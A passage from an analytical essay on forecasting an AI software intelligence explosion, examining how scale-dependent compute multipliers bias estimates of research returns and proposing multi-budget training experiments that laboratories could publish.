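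These numbers require very strong scale dependence. For a multiplier to rise from 2.5 to 3.3 while compute triples, the new recipe's exponent must be about 26 percent larger than the old one's. The architecture changes that Chen and colleagues tested raised the exponent by at most about 5 percent. With a 5 percent difference, a reported gain of 3.3 would correspond to about 3.2 on fixed hardware.

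The next table compares these cases with the long-run estimate that Forethought takes from Gundlach and colleagues. The last column assumes the same growth in research inputs in both calculations.

| Comparison | Gain with growing compute | Gain with fixed compute | Change in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year apart, Davidson's numbers | 3.3 | 2.5 | −24% |
| One year apart, exponent 5 percent larger | 3.3 | 3.2 | −5% |
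| From 2017 to 2025 | 21,400 | 155 | −49% |

The number of years a comparison spans matters far more than whether scale dependence exists. Comparing recipes afresh every year removes most of the bias, while measuring many years of progress against an LSTM doubles the estimate of r. Even the smaller correction could matter near the threshold for an explosion. If research inputs grow by a factor of 2.7 a year, the first of Davidson's two gains gives an r of about 1.2, which implies an explosion, and the second gives about 0.9, which does not.

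### Do laboratories compare recipes this often?

Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from year-on-year comparisons like this one, but no company has published its method. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that companies regularly find compute multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes about 2 and very occasionally about 10. His remark, which Josephson quotes, suggests that laboratories measure innovations individually, but it doesn't give the scale of the tests or the baseline.

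If companies multiply the results of separate small tests, their estimates could be wrong in other ways. They would miss growth in the multipliers at larger scale, which would bias the total downward for current hardware. They would also ignore the overlap between innovations that Gundlach and colleagues found, which would bias it upward.

OpenAI's loss record, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analyzed, doesn't settle the matter because it doesn't include each recipe's loss at several scales. To calculate Davidson's two gains, OpenAI would need the old recipe's loss curve and the new recipe's loss at the old budget.

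The reply also doesn't work for the published estimates of r that rely on Ho and colleagues' rate. That rate covers many years and both LSTMs and transformers, so it belongs closer to the last row of the table than to the first two, and the objection to it is still strong.

Another problem is that Davidson's correction changes the compute used to test the 2026 recipe but not the recipe itself. Researchers developed that recipe in a year when compute was growing. If larger experiments helped them find its best ideas, a company with fixed hardware might have had a worse recipe to test. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises the related question of how automated researchers with small experiment budgets would find algorithms that help only at large scale.

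Davidson and Josephson have disagreed on this point before. Davidson argued that researchers could extrapolate from small experiments, and noted that algorithmic progress hadn't slowed even though fewer groups could afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson answered that a leading laboratory's "small" experiment may now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which is large by the standards of a few years ago. Experiments this large could show that gains grow with scale, without a frontier run. That explains past progress, but it also supports Davidson's case, because a company with fixed hardware would still have enough chips to run them.

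Fixed hardware limits discovery less if many ideas remain to be found at the current scale. In Forethought's analogy, growing compute opens new pools of ideas and researchers gradually exhaust each one, so progress would slow if compute stopped growing. But the pool at 10^27 FLOP could be much richer than those at smaller scales, and automated researchers would be the first to search it thoroughly. Scale dependence could therefore make an explosion more likely than past progress suggests, although nobody has measured how many ideas become available at each level of compute.

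### The measurement to ask for

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experts disagree partly because they rely on flawed observational data. A fairly simple experiment would provide better data on scaling exponents. A laboratory would train its old and new recipes at several compute budgets, tune each one separately at every budget, and publish the losses alongside the compute used. Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share even their loss trends. This table would reveal more to competitors, so the laboratory could instead publish only the multipliers and their uncertainties, which are what forecasters need.

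The budgets should span at least four orders of magnitude. Between 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, the multiplier in the earlier table rises from 1.03 to 1.64 if the new exponent is 5 percent larger, and falls from 1.64 to 1.03 if it is 5 percent smaller. If the old recipe has a reducible loss of about 0.44 nats at 10^22 FLOP, a multiplier of 1.64 lowers the loss by about 0.015 nats more than a multiplier of 1.3. This difference is over five times the variation between seeds that Ajroldi and colleagues measured, but about the size of the tuning errors that may have distorted the comparisons of Muon with AdamW. Forecasters should therefore also ask how far the laboratory searched around each recipe's best settings at the largest budget.

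Both recipes should use the same training data and test text. A separate pair of runs could measure the gain from newer data, which may change differently with scale. Both loss curves should also be fitted with the same irreducible loss, so that an error in it doesn't look like a difference in slope.

For forecasting progress on fixed hardware, the most useful measurement is the new recipe's loss at the previous year's frontier budget. Training a model only for this comparison would be expensive, taking a third as much compute as the new frontier model in Davidson's example. A laboratory could instead train with a tenth of the old budget, 10^24 FLOP, and extrapolate to 10^25. A 5 percent error in the ratio of the exponents would then change the multiplier at 10^25 FLOP by about 12 percent, whereas the same error would change it by a factor of 2 in an extrapolation from 10^20 to 10^26.
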